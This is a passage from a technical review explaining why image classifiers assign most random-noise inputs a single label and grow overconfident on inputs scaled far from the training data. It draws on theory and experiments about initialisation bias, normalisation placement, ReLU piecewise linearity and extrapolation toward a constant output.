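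A theoretical result for very wide, fully connected networks shows that some averaging persists through many layers. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained on images that were almost entirely independent noise. At infinite width, such a network depends on its images only through their overlaps. The overlap of two images is the average product of their corresponding pixels. The researchers showed that each overlap is a fixed value plus a fluctuation that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. They also found that only the mean and variance of the noise affect the class information that the network learns.

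They tested their networks mainly on clean images, so their result does not show how often a network assigns each label to noise. Similar arithmetic implies that all noise images have nearly the same overlap with a given training image. This would make a network's outputs on noise similar, unless training makes it very sensitive to the small remaining differences.

### Comparison with measured label shares

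Logistic regression tests this most directly because it is exactly linear. In Borji and Lin's experiment, it labeled 56% of the noise inputs 6 and 23% of them 2, which is consistent with a fixed part no larger than the fluctuations. Their convolutional network gave 91.5% of the noise inputs one label, as expected if its layers increase $m/s$. However, one of their two networks without convolutions gave 86.2% of them a single label, so a very uneven split does not require averaging over the positions of a convolutional filter.

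The weights Kolesnikov and Semenova published suggest that the worked example is not extreme. In the output layer of their first MNIST network, the weights for 6 are on average 0.103 larger than those for 1, the digit with the next largest mean weight. If the two sets of weights are otherwise unrelated, their differences have a spread of about 1.9, so the mean difference is about one-nineteenth of the spread. In the example that gave class $j$ 83% of the images, it was one-fiftieth. The layer also has 3,380 inputs instead of 784. If its units responded to noise independently, all with the same mean and with a standard deviation equal to that mean, 6 would score higher than 1 on about 99.9% of noise images. Real units would not meet these conditions exactly, and Kolesnikov and Semenova did not test the network on noise images.

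The digit 6 also has the largest mean weight in their second network, and Borji and Lin's logistic regression assigned it to noise more often than any other label. But the convolutional network of Roberts and colleagues assigned it least often, so the digit alone does not determine how much of the noise receives its label.

Full-sized ImageNet networks also give most noise images a single label. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* describes a test with 1,000 Gaussian noise images that matched the mean and variance of the dataset. BN-Inception labelled 99.3% of them "chain mail", VGG16 labelled 98.9% "doormat", and ResNet-50 labelled 78.8% "window screen". These labels fit the idea that the networks respond to texture. If a network subtracts the dataset's mean from its inputs, this noise would be centred on zero, so brightness alone probably does not explain the results,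 but the fixed responses that ReLUs create could. Global average pooling is not essential, because VGG16 does not use it and still gave almost all the noise images one label.

Borji and Lin's results on small ImageNet inputs are harder to explain. At that size the last pooling step has nothing to average, which might help explain why the two ResNets used more than 400 labels. But GoogLeNet and DenseNet201 also shrink their inputs 32-fold, and they used one and two labels, respectively. Their fixed part must have been large relative to the fluctuations for some other reason. The images were also smooth Gabor mixtures, so the calculation for independent pixels does not apply to them.

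Inception-v4 may be an exception to the pattern of nearly constant responses. *Cautious Deep Learning* reports that the network gave "Kite" an average probability of 0.084 on 100 noise images, with a standard error of 0.028. That standard error implies a standard deviation of 0.28 between images, about the largest possible with that average. The network would then have given "Kite" a probability near 1 on about eight images and near 0 on the rest. If 0.028 is actually the standard deviation between images, the probability hardly varied.

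The averaging argument explains why some label can dominate, but not which one. In *What do CNN neurons learn*, Dai (2020) studied why a CIFAR-10 network labelled nearly all noise images "bird". Dai found that "bird" did not have the highest output bias and that the weighted sum of the features was not small, and so rejected the explanation that noise activates none of the network's filters and the class with the highest bias wins. These findings are consistent with a fixed part of each class's score that comes mainly from the average feature responses.

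Dai got the same label after retraining from different starting weights and after switching to VGG-16, and concluded that the dataset was the likely cause. But *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* reports that three of four other CIFAR-10 networks labelled most noise "cat", and the fourth labelled all of it "bird". The paper suggests that networks use these classes as a default because cats and birds appear in many shapes and postures. Dai clustered the bird images to look for anything unusual and found nothing. The dataset seems to limit which labels are likely to dominate, but the network can still affect which of them does.

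## How untrained networks already favour one label

Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2024) showed in *Initial Guessing Bias* that many common designs of untrained network give most inputs the same label, whether the inputs are noise or photographs, even though the weights are random and the network has not learned from any labelled example. As in a trained classifier, this happens when the gap between two logits has a fixed part that is large relative to how much the gap varies between inputs. Before training, the typical size of the fixed part depends only on the network's design and the kind of input, so theorists can calculate it.

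### The centre and spread of each logit

Suppose a network keeps one random draw of weights while a large dataset passes through it. The logit $O_c$ of each class takes a different value for each input. Francazi and colleagues proved a theorem about these logits for a fully connected network with very wide hidden layers and bias terms of zero, given inputs of independent Gaussian noise. The weights come from Kaiming initialisation, a standard scheme that draws them from a bell curve with mean zero and a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to the layer. In the limit of infinite width,

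$$O_c \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_c, V_{\text{data}}) \ \text{over the inputs}, \qquad \mu_c \sim \mathcal{N}(0, V_{\text{weights}}) \ \text{over draws of the weights}$$

where $\mathcal{N}(a, b)$ is a bell curve with mean $a$ and variance $b$. In words, the logits of every class vary by the same amount from input to input, but each class has its own centre, which depends on the draw of the weights. The ratio $\gamma = V_{\text{weights}} / V_{\text{data}}$ measures how far apart the centres typically are compared with the spread around them.

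With two classes, the gap $O_0 - O_1$ has mean $\mu_0 - \mu_1$ and variance $2V_{\text{data}}$ over the inputs. Class 0 therefore receives the label share

$$G_0 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_0 - \mu_1}{\sqrt{2V_{\text{data}}}}\right) = \Phi(\sqrt{\gamma}\,\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and variance 1 that takes a new value for each draw of the weights. The typical size of the ratio $m/s$ from the previous section is thus $\sqrt{\gamma}$.

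If $\gamma$ is close to zero, nearly every draw of the weights splits the inputs evenly. If $\gamma$ is very large, nearly every draw gives almost all the inputs to one class. Bassi, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Meets Trainability*, point out that at $\gamma = 1$ a class is equally likely to receive any share of the inputs between 0 and 1. Either class is equally likely to be favoured, so each still receives half the inputs on average over many draws.

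### Activations, pooling and input scaling

An untrained network with one hidden layer has no bias towards one label exactly when the output of each hidden unit, after the activation function and any pooling, averages zero over the data. Otherwise, the final layer multiplies the non-zero averages by different random weights for each class, so the average output over the data differs between classes.

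Tanh meets this condition when the inputs are centred on zero, because its positive and negative outputs cancel. ReLU does not. For a standard normal input, its output has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58, so $\gamma \approx 0.40^2/0.58^2 \approx 0.47$. By the formula for $G_0$, about 6% of such networks would assign at least 90% of the inputs to one of two classes. Francazi and colleagues found that shifting the ReLU by a suitable constant removes the bias.

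In a comparison of two small untrained convolutional networks on cat and dog photographs, the network with tanh and average pooling usually split the photographs about evenly, while the one with ReLU and max pooling usually gave nearly all of them one label. The networks differed in both activation and pooling, but max pooling can create the bias by itself, because the largest of several values centred on zero is usually positive. This bias grows with the number of values pooled. Average pooling cannot create it, because the average of such values is also centred on zero.

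After a ReLU, though, average pooling should strengthen the bias, because it shrinks only the fluctuations. If each pooling step combines four independent ReLU units, $\gamma$ rises from 0.47 to about 1.9 with average pooling and 2.4 with max pooling. Replacing max pooling with average pooling would therefore reduce the bias only slightly in this case.

Input scaling can also create the bias. Uniform noise between 0 and 1 has a squared mean of 0.25 and a variance of 1/12, and their ratio gives $\gamma = 3$ even for a linear classifier with random weights. About 46% of such classifiers would assign at least 90% of the noise inputs to one of two classes. Centring the noise on zero reduces $\gamma$ to zero. Francazi and colleagues proved that $\gamma$ grows without limit as the inputs move further from zero.

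These calculations assume independent pixels, but the researchers also found the bias with real images in convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers. The bias was stronger with real images than with unstructured noise, and they attribute the difference to correlations within the images.

### Depth and signal propagation

Francazi et al. found that adding layers amplifies the bias if another design choice has created it, but does not cause it on its own. An older theory of signal propagation, developed by Poole et al. and Schoenholz et al. in 2016, describes how the amplification works. They followed two fixed inputs through a random network and calculated the correlation $c$ between the signals the inputs produce in each layer. If $c$ approaches 1, the network maps the two inputs to nearly the same output.

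Bassi and colleagues proved that the two theories describe the same quantity. For inputs that are uncorrelated at the start,

$$c = \frac{\gamma}{1 + \gamma}$$

This is because each input's signal is the sum of a centre common to all inputs and a part specific to that input. The correlation is the fraction of the total variance that comes from the common centre.

A standard formula gives the correlation after one more wide ReLU layer with zero bias terms:

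$$c_{\text{next}} = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\sqrt{1 - c^2} + c\,(\pi - \arccos c)\right)$$

Starting from $c = 0$ and applying it repeatedly gives the following values. The last column follows from the formula for $G_0$.

| Hidden layers | Correlation $c$ | Bias ratio $\gamma$ | Networks giving one of two classes at least 90% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 19% |
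| 5 | 0.74 | 2.8 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 6.8 | 62% |

In a tanh network with zero bias terms, two uncorrelated inputs stay uncorrelated at any depth. Random bias terms make the two signals correlated, because they add the same amount to the signal of every input. Small initial weights then lead to an "ordered" phase, in which the correlation $c$ converges to 1, so $\gamma$ grows without limit with depth. Larger weights lead to a "chaotic" phase, in which $c$ settles at a lower value. The rule that depth cannot create a preference for one label therefore depends on starting with zero bias terms.

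The phases also affect training because gradients, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights, shrink towards zero over many layers in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. Deep networks train best at the border between the two, called the edge of chaos. Bassi and colleagues found that networks at this border start with a strong bias towards one class, and that the bias disappears early in training. A strong initial bias therefore does not necessarily mean that the initialisation was badly chosen.

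In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) tested six very small untrained networks as a control. Each had two hidden layers of three or four ReLU units and the default initialisation of the PyTorch software library. The task was to say which quadrant a point in the plane belonged to. On 1,000 random points, five of the networks gave every point the same label, and the sixth did so for all points outside a region in one corner. Trained networks of the same two designs labelled 99.7% and 99.9% of the points correctly. PyTorch's default combines small weights with random bias terms, which would produce the ordered phase in a wide network. The result fits the theory, although the theory is only a rough guide to layers this small.

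### Normalisation before or after the ReLU

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which the original theory left out. Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2025), in *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, extended it to two common types. Batch normalisation rescales each unit using its mean and spread over a batch of inputs. Layer normalisation uses the mean and spread of all the units in a layer for a single input. In untrained fully connected ReLU networks, the position of the layer matters as much as its type:

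| Type | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | Moderate bias that does not grow with depth | Nearly even split |
| Layer normalisation | Bias that grows with depth | Nearly even split |

Most of the table follows from the condition that hidden units must average zero. Batch normalisation after the ReLU subtracts each unit's average response, so it removes the bias. Layer normalisation after the ReLU works similarly, because random ReLU units have about the same average response, so subtracting the layer's mean cancels it.

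Batch normalisation placed before the ReLU centres each unit on zero, but the ReLU then gives it a positive average again. The bias therefore stays at about the level of a network with one hidden layer. Layer normalisation placed before the ReLU subtracts the mean across the layer's units, which is already close to zero in a wide layer. Each unit therefore keeps its own offset, and the bias builds up as it would without normalisation.

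The distribution of label shares was similar when the researchers replaced the noise with CIFAR-10 photographs. It differed more on MNIST, where many pixels have similar values in every image, but normalising before the ReLU still produced more bias than normalising after it.

### A random perceptron on Boolean inputs

For one very simple classifier, the distribution of label shares has an exact form. A perceptron without a threshold labels an input 1 if the weighted sum $w \cdot x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, considered all $2^n$ inputs made of $n$ zeros and ones. Let $T$ be the number of inputs that the perceptron labels 1. If the distribution of the weights is unchanged by reversing the sign of any weight, as it is for independent bell curves centred on zero, then

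$$P(T = t) = 2^{-n} \quad \text{for } t = 0, 1, \dots, 2^n - 1$$

$T$ cannot equal $2^n$, because the weighted sum of the all-zero input is always 0.

The proof draws the sizes of the weights first, then their signs. All $2^n$ sign patterns are equally likely, so it is enough to show that each pattern gives a different $T$, whatever the sizes. For example, if the sizes are 1 and 2, the weights $(1, 2)$ give the label 1 to three of the four inputs, $(-1, 2)$ give it to two, $(1, -2)$ give it to one and $(-1, -2)$ give it to none.

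For the general case, let $N$ be the set of positions with negative weights. Swapping 0 and 1 at these positions in every input only reorders the inputs, so it leaves $T$ unchanged. After the swap, the perceptron labels an input 1 exactly when the sizes at the positions of its ones have a larger total than the sizes in $N$. So $T$ is the number of sets of positions with a larger total than $N$. If no two sets have the same total, which is practically certain for weights drawn from a continuous distribution, then $T = 0$ when $N$ is the set with the largest total, $T = 1$ when it is the set with the next largest, and so on up to $2^n - 1$. Each pattern of signs gives a different $N$, so each value of $T$ occurs for exactly one pattern.

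About 10% of random perceptrons therefore have a $T$ in the lowest tenth of the range and about 10% in the highest, so about 20% give at least 90% of the inputs the same label. A random Boolean function, which labels each input by a separate coin toss, almost never does this. With $n = 10$ there are 1,024 inputs, and the probability is below one in $10^{140}$ by Hoeffding's inequality.

The theorem on initial guessing bias agrees with this result for large $n$. A digit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has a squared mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, so $\gamma = 1$ and every label share is equally likely. The result depends on coding the digits as 0 and 1. If they are −1 and 1, changing the sign of every digit in an input changes the sign of its weighted sum, so the perceptron labels exactly half the inputs 1 unless some weighted sums are zero.

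Mingard and colleagues, who were studying why neural networks generalise well, describe the result as a bias towards functions with low entropy. The entropy here is 1 bit if the function splits the inputs evenly and 0 if it gives them all the same label. Few functions are very lopsided, so each of them is far more likely than it would be if all functions were equally likely. The function that labels every input 0 has probability $2^{-n}$, which is 1 in 128 for $n = 7$, but a Boolean function chosen uniformly at random would be all zeros with probability only $2^{-128}$. They also proved that, in the limit of infinite width, adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias for any distribution of inputs. In their experiments, giving the perceptron a random threshold strengthened it too.

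### How many changes flip a label

Random deep networks are also insensitive to small changes in their input. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, studied wide ReLU networks that sort strings of $n$ digits, each −1 or 1, into two classes. They proved that, for large $n$, the nearest string with a different label differs on average in at least

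$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi \ln n}}$$

digits. If the digits are reversed one at a time in random order, the number of reversals before the label changes grows in proportion to $n$. A rough argument gives at least $n/4$, and simulations with two hidden layers gave about $n/3$. For a random Boolean function, the nearest string with a different label is typically one digit away, and it takes an average of two random reversals to reach one.

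For a black-and-white image of 784 pixels, the formula gives a distance of about 4 pixels to the nearest image with a different label, but it would take about 260 random pixel changes to change the label. Even in an untrained network, a well-chosen change can therefore be about 60 times smaller than a random one.

Reversing one digit of an $n$-digit input changes the output by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The effects of random reversals partly cancel, so it takes a number of them proportional to $n$ to shift the output by its typical size. A search can pick digits that all push the output in the same direction, so fewer reversals are needed.

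Insensitivity to small changes does not by itself make one label more common. The random perceptron on digits of −1 and 1 is similarly insensitive, but it gives each label to half the strings. Two random strings differ in about half their digits, so whether they get the same label depends on how the network responds to large differences, which the correlation $c$ measures.

De Palma and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST and found that the distance to the nearest differently labelled input grew with $n$ in the same way. Correctly classified digits were further from the border between classes than misclassified ones.

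### What training removes

A network cannot classify a balanced dataset well while it gives most of the images one label. If there are $K$ equally common classes and the network assigns a fraction $G_c$ of the images to class $c$, at most $1/K$ of all the images can be correct assignments to that class. The rest of $G_c$ must be errors, so

$$\text{accuracy} \leq 1 - \left(\max_c G_c - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

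If a network assigns 90% of images to one of ten equally common classes, its accuracy cannot exceed 20%. Training must therefore remove this bias on real images. The bound does not apply to noise, which is not part of the training loss.

Francazi and colleagues trained an MLP-Mixer, an image classifier built from fully connected layers, to distinguish cats from dogs, and measured how long its initial bias towards one label took to disappear. They varied the bias by shifting the inputs, without changing the architecture. A stronger initial bias took longer to disappear, and accuracy rose as the bias faded. ResNets and vision transformers behaved similarly. Training could become extremely slow when the initial bias was very strong.

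The position of the normalisation layers had a comparable effect on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10. The standard design puts batch normalisation before the ReLU. In *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, moving it after the ReLU reduced the initial bias, and the network learned faster. A difference in test accuracy remained after the training curves had come together, so the starting point may have had a lasting effect. But moving the layers also changes the trained network, which could explain the difference.

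The effect of the initial bias also depends on the loss function. In *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025) examined two losses designed to tolerate mislabelled training data and found that the initial bias can prevent these losses from guiding training. This is probably because such losses give less weight to examples if the network assigns their given label a very low probability. At the start of training, these can include most examples outside the favoured classes.

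How a network is trained determines whether its starting weights still affect it afterwards. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 from starting weights of different overall sizes. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training algorithm, with a low learning rate and batches of 128 images. Test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest, although every network fitted more than 99.5% of the training images. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed this range.

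Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, reduced the range to 4.3 percentage points. A well-tuned version of SGD removed it and reached 94.2% accuracy. This version used a higher learning rate, momentum, altered copies of the training images, and weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Das and colleagues varied the size of the starting weights rather than the favoured label, and they tested on photographs. Their result makes it plausible that a gently trained network keeps some of its initial preferences, but less likely that one trained with modern methods does.

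Evidence on whether the initial preference for one label survives training is indirect. The label an untrained network favours varies randomly with its starting weights. If that label also determined how the trained network labelled noise, retraining from new starting weights would usually produce a different dominant label. Dai's CIFAR-10 network still favoured "bird" after retraining from new weights, which suggests that training had replaced the initial preference.

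On MNIST, the starting weights could more directly influence how the network labels noise, through the weights on pixels that are black in every training image. The training images don't change these weights, but weight decay would gradually shrink them.

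## Why confidence rises when inputs are scaled outward

Multiplying an image by a constant greater than 1 makes its pixel values larger but leaves the pattern the same. Hein and colleagues proved that as the constant grows, the confidence of an ordinary ReLU network tends to 1 for almost every starting image, including noise. This happens because the network behaves like a linear classifier far enough from the origin, so the gaps between its logits grow with the scale of the input.

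### Why the network becomes linear far out

For a given input, each hidden unit of a ReLU network is either on (positive) or off (zero). If we fix which units are on, every layer only multiplies and adds, and each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant:

$$z_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

Such a function is called affine. The weights $v_k$ and the constant $a_k$ depend only on which units are on. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ on-off patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many regions with one affine function in each. Convolutions, skip connections and average pooling fit this description because they are linear. Max pooling adds only finitely many regions. Batch normalisation also fits because at test time it normally applies a fixed shift and rescaling saved from training.

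Each region has flat boundaries, which makes it convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The ray $\alpha x$ starts at the origin and passes through the image $x$ as $\alpha$ grows. Once the ray leaves a region, it cannot return, because convexity would require the points between its exit and its return to lie in the region too. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

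### From growing gaps to high confidence

Let $v_k$ and $a_k$ now be the weights and constants in that last region. The gap between the logits of classes $j$ and $k$ is

$$z_j(\alpha x) - z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_j - v_k)\cdot x + (a_j - a_k)$$

Let $j$ be the class with the largest value of $v_j \cdot x$. If no other class ties with it, the slope $d_k = (v_j - v_k)\cdot x$ is positive for every other class $k$. The probability of class $j$ is

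$$p_j = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq j} e^{-(\alpha d_k + a_j - a_k)}}$$

Each exponential shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, so $p_j$ tends to 1.

A tie between $j$ and $k$ requires $(v_j - v_k)\cdot x = 0$. If the two weight vectors differ, the inputs that satisfy this equation form a flat surface with no volume, like a line in a plane, so almost no input lies on a ray that ends in a tie.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weight vectors in any region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition, unless its output is constant. The condition could still fail in some directions, for example if every unit in the last hidden layer outputs zero along a ray, in which case the logits and the confidence stop changing.

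The proof does not depend on training, so the theorem also applies to untrained ReLU networks. The training data matter only because they occupy a limited part of the input space, which every ray eventually leaves.

### A two-class example

Suppose a ray is already in its last region at $\alpha = 1$, and the logit of class A minus that of class B is $0.8\alpha - 1$.

| Scale $\alpha$ | Logit gap | Label | Confidence |
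|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | B | 55.0% |
| 2 | 0.6 | A | 64.6% |
| 5 | 3.0 | A | 95.3% |
| 9.9 | 6.9 | A | 99.9% |
| 20 | 15.0 | A | 99.99997% |

With two classes, a confidence of 99.9% requires a gap of $\ln 999 \approx 6.91$, which gives $\alpha = 7.91/0.8 \approx 9.9$. Because the gap grows linearly with $\alpha$, the probability left for class B shrinks exponentially.

Because of the constant −1, the classifier predicts class B at small scales. The label changes at $\alpha = 1.25$, where the confidence is 50%, so confidence can fall before it rises. In a real network, the ray may also cross several regions first, each with its own weights.

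In a linear classifier with equal biases, scaling the noise changes the confidence but not the share of inputs assigned to each label, just as scaling the weights does. In the earlier example, the classifier assigned almost all the noise to one class, with a typical confidence of 98%. Doubling every pixel value would raise that confidence to 99.96%.

Temperature scaling, a common way to reduce overconfidence, divides all the logits by a constant. This delays the effect but does not prevent it. In the two-class example, dividing by 10 raises the scale at which confidence reaches 99.9% from 9.9 to about 88.

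### Scaled noise in trained networks

Hein and colleagues tested the theorem on 10,000 uniform noise images. For each image, they searched for the smallest scaling factor, starting from 1, that raised the confidence to 99.9%. They then repeated the scaling, brought the pixel values back into the valid range, and counted how many images still received more than 95% confidence. The table gives the results for networks with ordinary training. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

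| Training data | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% confidence after return to the valid range |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Each median comes from a single trained network, and the MNIST network had a different architecture from the others, so the differences may not be due to the dataset. Training on noise raised the median factor to $3.0 \times 10^{15}$ on MNIST but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

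The theorem does not apply to the results in the last column, because returning the values to the valid range changes the pattern of the image. After scaling by 8.1, for instance, every value that began above 0.12 exceeds 1 and is cut to 1. About 88% of the values are then at their maximum, so the image is mostly white with scattered specks. The networks were evidently confident about such images too, but this is a separate empirical finding.

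*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether confidence could still identify uniform noise as out-of-distribution after the noise was multiplied by 10,000. At a threshold that 95% of in-distribution images passed, between 99.4% and 100% of the scaled noise also passed in ordinary networks trained on five datasets. Confidence is therefore useless for detecting noise at this scale, although it separated unscaled uniform noise from digits almost perfectly in Hendrycks and Gimpel's small MNIST network.

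In a second test, Rashid and colleagues started from a noise image and moved a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. Between 99.7% and 100% of these inputs passed. The proof also covers this case, because a ray from any starting point eventually stays in one region.

### Averaging over several networks

Averaging the predictions of many plausible networks can keep the confidence below 1. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced a network's single set of weights with a bell curve of plausible weights. If $g$ is the logit gap between two classes and $\tau$ is its standard deviation over the plausible weights, the averaged prediction is approximately that of a single network with the gap

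$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{1 + \pi\tau^2/8}}$$

Far from the origin, $g$ and $\tau$ both grow in proportion to $\alpha$, so this ratio levels off. If $\tau = 0.5\alpha$ in the two-class example, confidence settles at about 93%. Greater uncertainty about the weights lowers this limit, but it also lowers confidence on familiar images. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes that the limit is not necessarily 50%, which would express complete uncertainty.

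Averaging a few separately trained ReLU networks is less reliable. When inputs are scaled far outward, each network assigns nearly all the probability to one class, so the averaged probability of a class approaches the share of networks that choose it. With five networks, the averaged confidence tends to 100% if they all choose the same class and to 80% if one disagrees. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that several more elaborate uncertainty measures also converge to fixed values on extreme inputs, so they too stop responding to distance.

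### A classifier that becomes unsure far away

High confidence far from the data is not inevitable for every classifier. A radial basis function (RBF) network builds its logits from bumps centred on the training examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{ki}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}$$

A larger $\gamma$ makes the bumps narrower. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so all the logits are too, and the softmax gives each class nearly the same probability.

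Hein and colleagues calculated how far is far enough. Let $r$ be the distance from the input to the nearest training example. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights $c_{ki}$, and let $A$ be the largest of these totals. No logit gap can then exceed $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$. It follows that every class probability is within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ if

$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln\!\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\varepsilon)}\right)$$

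For $\gamma = 1$, $K = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $A = 100$, the inner logarithm is $\ln 1.1 \approx 0.0953$. The right-hand side is then $\ln 1049 \approx 6.96$, so the required distance is about 2.6. Beyond that distance, every class has a probability between 9% and 11%. Making the weights 100 times larger would only increase it to 3.4.

Under this guarantee, a genuine image of a known class also gets nearly even probabilities if it lies that far from every training example, so the bumps must be wide enough to cover new images of the known classes. Hein and colleagues described obtaining a similar guarantee for neural networks as an important open problem. Later designs provide their own guarantees. For example, Rashid and colleagues add a class, and *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) uses a separate discriminator.

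### Limits of the theorem

The theorem concerns inputs scaled up without limit, but pixel values are bounded. The brightest of 784 uniform random pixels is typically about 0.999, so a noise image can barely be scaled up before it leaves the valid range. The theorem also does not specify the distance at which the last region begins. A network's confidence on valid noise images therefore has to be measured.

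The theorem does not determine the predicted label, which depends on the weights in the last region and on the direction of the ray. Two noise images can therefore get different labels, each at nearly 100% confidence.

The proof also requires a piecewise affine network. If the last hidden layer uses tanh, its outputs stay between −1 and 1, so the logits are bounded and the confidence cannot tend to 1. GELU, a smooth activation function common in transformers, is not piecewise affine either, but it approaches ReLU for large inputs. A GELU network without normalisation would probably behave much like a ReLU network when its inputs are very large.

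### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation removes the overall scale of a hidden vector. For example, it turns both (1, 2, 3) and (100, 200, 300) into (−1.22, 0, 1.22). If the layers before the normalisation are piecewise affine, their output far along a ray has the form $\alpha u + c$, where $\alpha$ is the input's scaling factor and $u$ and $c$ are fixed vectors. As $\alpha$ grows, $c$ becomes negligible and the normalised vector usually approaches a fixed value, so the logits do too.

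Rashid and colleagues point out that confidence can tend to 1 only if the gaps between logits grow without limit, and that layer normalisation prevents this growth when all later layers depend on its output. Batch normalisation does not prevent it, because its stored averages do not adapt to an extreme input.

Layer normalisation bounds the logit gap, which prevents confidence from converging to exactly 1, but the gap can still be large enough to give high confidence. A normalised vector with 256 entries has a length of at most 16, before any learned scale and offset. If the final layer comes next and the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, the gap could reach 16, which corresponds to a confidence of about 99.99999%.

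How large the outputs become depends on training. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied the output of infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence with squared error, averaged over random starting weights. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make this average grow without limit as the input moves outward. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps it bounded for every training set.

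The bound depends on the architecture and the training data. Ziomek and colleagues also showed that no single bound covers all the weights that minimise the training loss, so the bound depends on which of these weights gradient descent reaches. The result does not apply directly to ordinary classifiers, because cross-entropy training can keep increasing the logit gaps even after the network classifies every training image correctly.

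Their experiments with finite networks agreed with the theory. They trained small ReLU networks on points from a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Beyond the training range, networks without layer normalisation continued the trend from the edge of that range, while those with it soon levelled off. Where the normalisation was placed made little difference.

Networks with layer normalisation also did better at predicting a structural property of proteins larger than any in the training set. They explained 50% of the variance, compared with 31% for the network without it, although the two kinds did about equally well on smaller proteins. Levelling off is not always an advantage, because on the straight-line data the network that continued the trend was closer to the truth.

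### Transformers

Most layer normalisations in a transformer do not bound its output by themselves. In the common "pre-norm" design, each block normalises its input and adds its result to a running total, the residual stream. This total is not normalised, so the scale of a large input can persist to the end of the network. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) proves that the output is bounded if a final normalisation comes directly before the output layer, as in standard transformers. The proof also covers RMSNorm, which rescales the vector without subtracting its mean. The same argument bounds each logit of a classifier.

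Some vision transformers predict the label from an extra token that starts with the same value for every image. In a pre-norm design, the image can affect this token only through normalised copies of the other tokens, so the token's representation stays bounded even without a final normalisation.

Naim and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers to predict the value of a polynomial from example points. When the query was far outside the training range, the predictions stopped following the polynomial and levelled off at fixed values. Retraining without the final normalisation removed this limit on the outputs but did not make the predictions accurate. On straight lines with coefficients up to ten times larger than in training, the mean squared error was 36.0 without the final normalisation and 27.1 with it. The experiments confirm that outputs can level off, but they do not show how confident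 a vision transformer would be on scaled noise, because these models predicted numbers rather than classes.

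## Why outputs often drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs

An input can become less familiar without becoming larger, for example when someone rotates a digit or blurs a photograph. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's outputs often become more alike as such inputs become less familiar. The outputs tend to approach the optimal constant solution, which is the output that would minimise the training loss if the network had to give the same output for every input. For a classifier with equally common classes, this solution gives every class the same probability, whereas scaling an input up leads to near certainty about one class.

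### What the constant is

For $N$ training labels $y_i$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}$, the optimal constant solution is

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

where $f$ is one output used for every input. Suppose class $k$ makes up a fraction $q_k$ of the training labels and the constant output gives it probability $p_k$. The average cross-entropy loss is then $-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k$, which is smallest when $p_k = q_k$ for every class.

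For a classifier trained on equal numbers of images of each of the ten digits, the constant is 10% for each digit. But if 95% of the images in a medical dataset show healthy tissue, the constant is 95% "healthy". A classifier that drifts towards this constant on unfamiliar inputs could be very confident about them, so the drift implies low confidence only if no class dominates the training data.

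Under squared error, the constant is the average training label. Under a third loss, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, a network learns to output a mean and a standard deviation for each input. The constant solution is then the mean and standard deviation of all the training labels.

### Eight datasets and three losses

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on less familiar inputs of the same general kind.

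| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted photographs | ResNet-20 |
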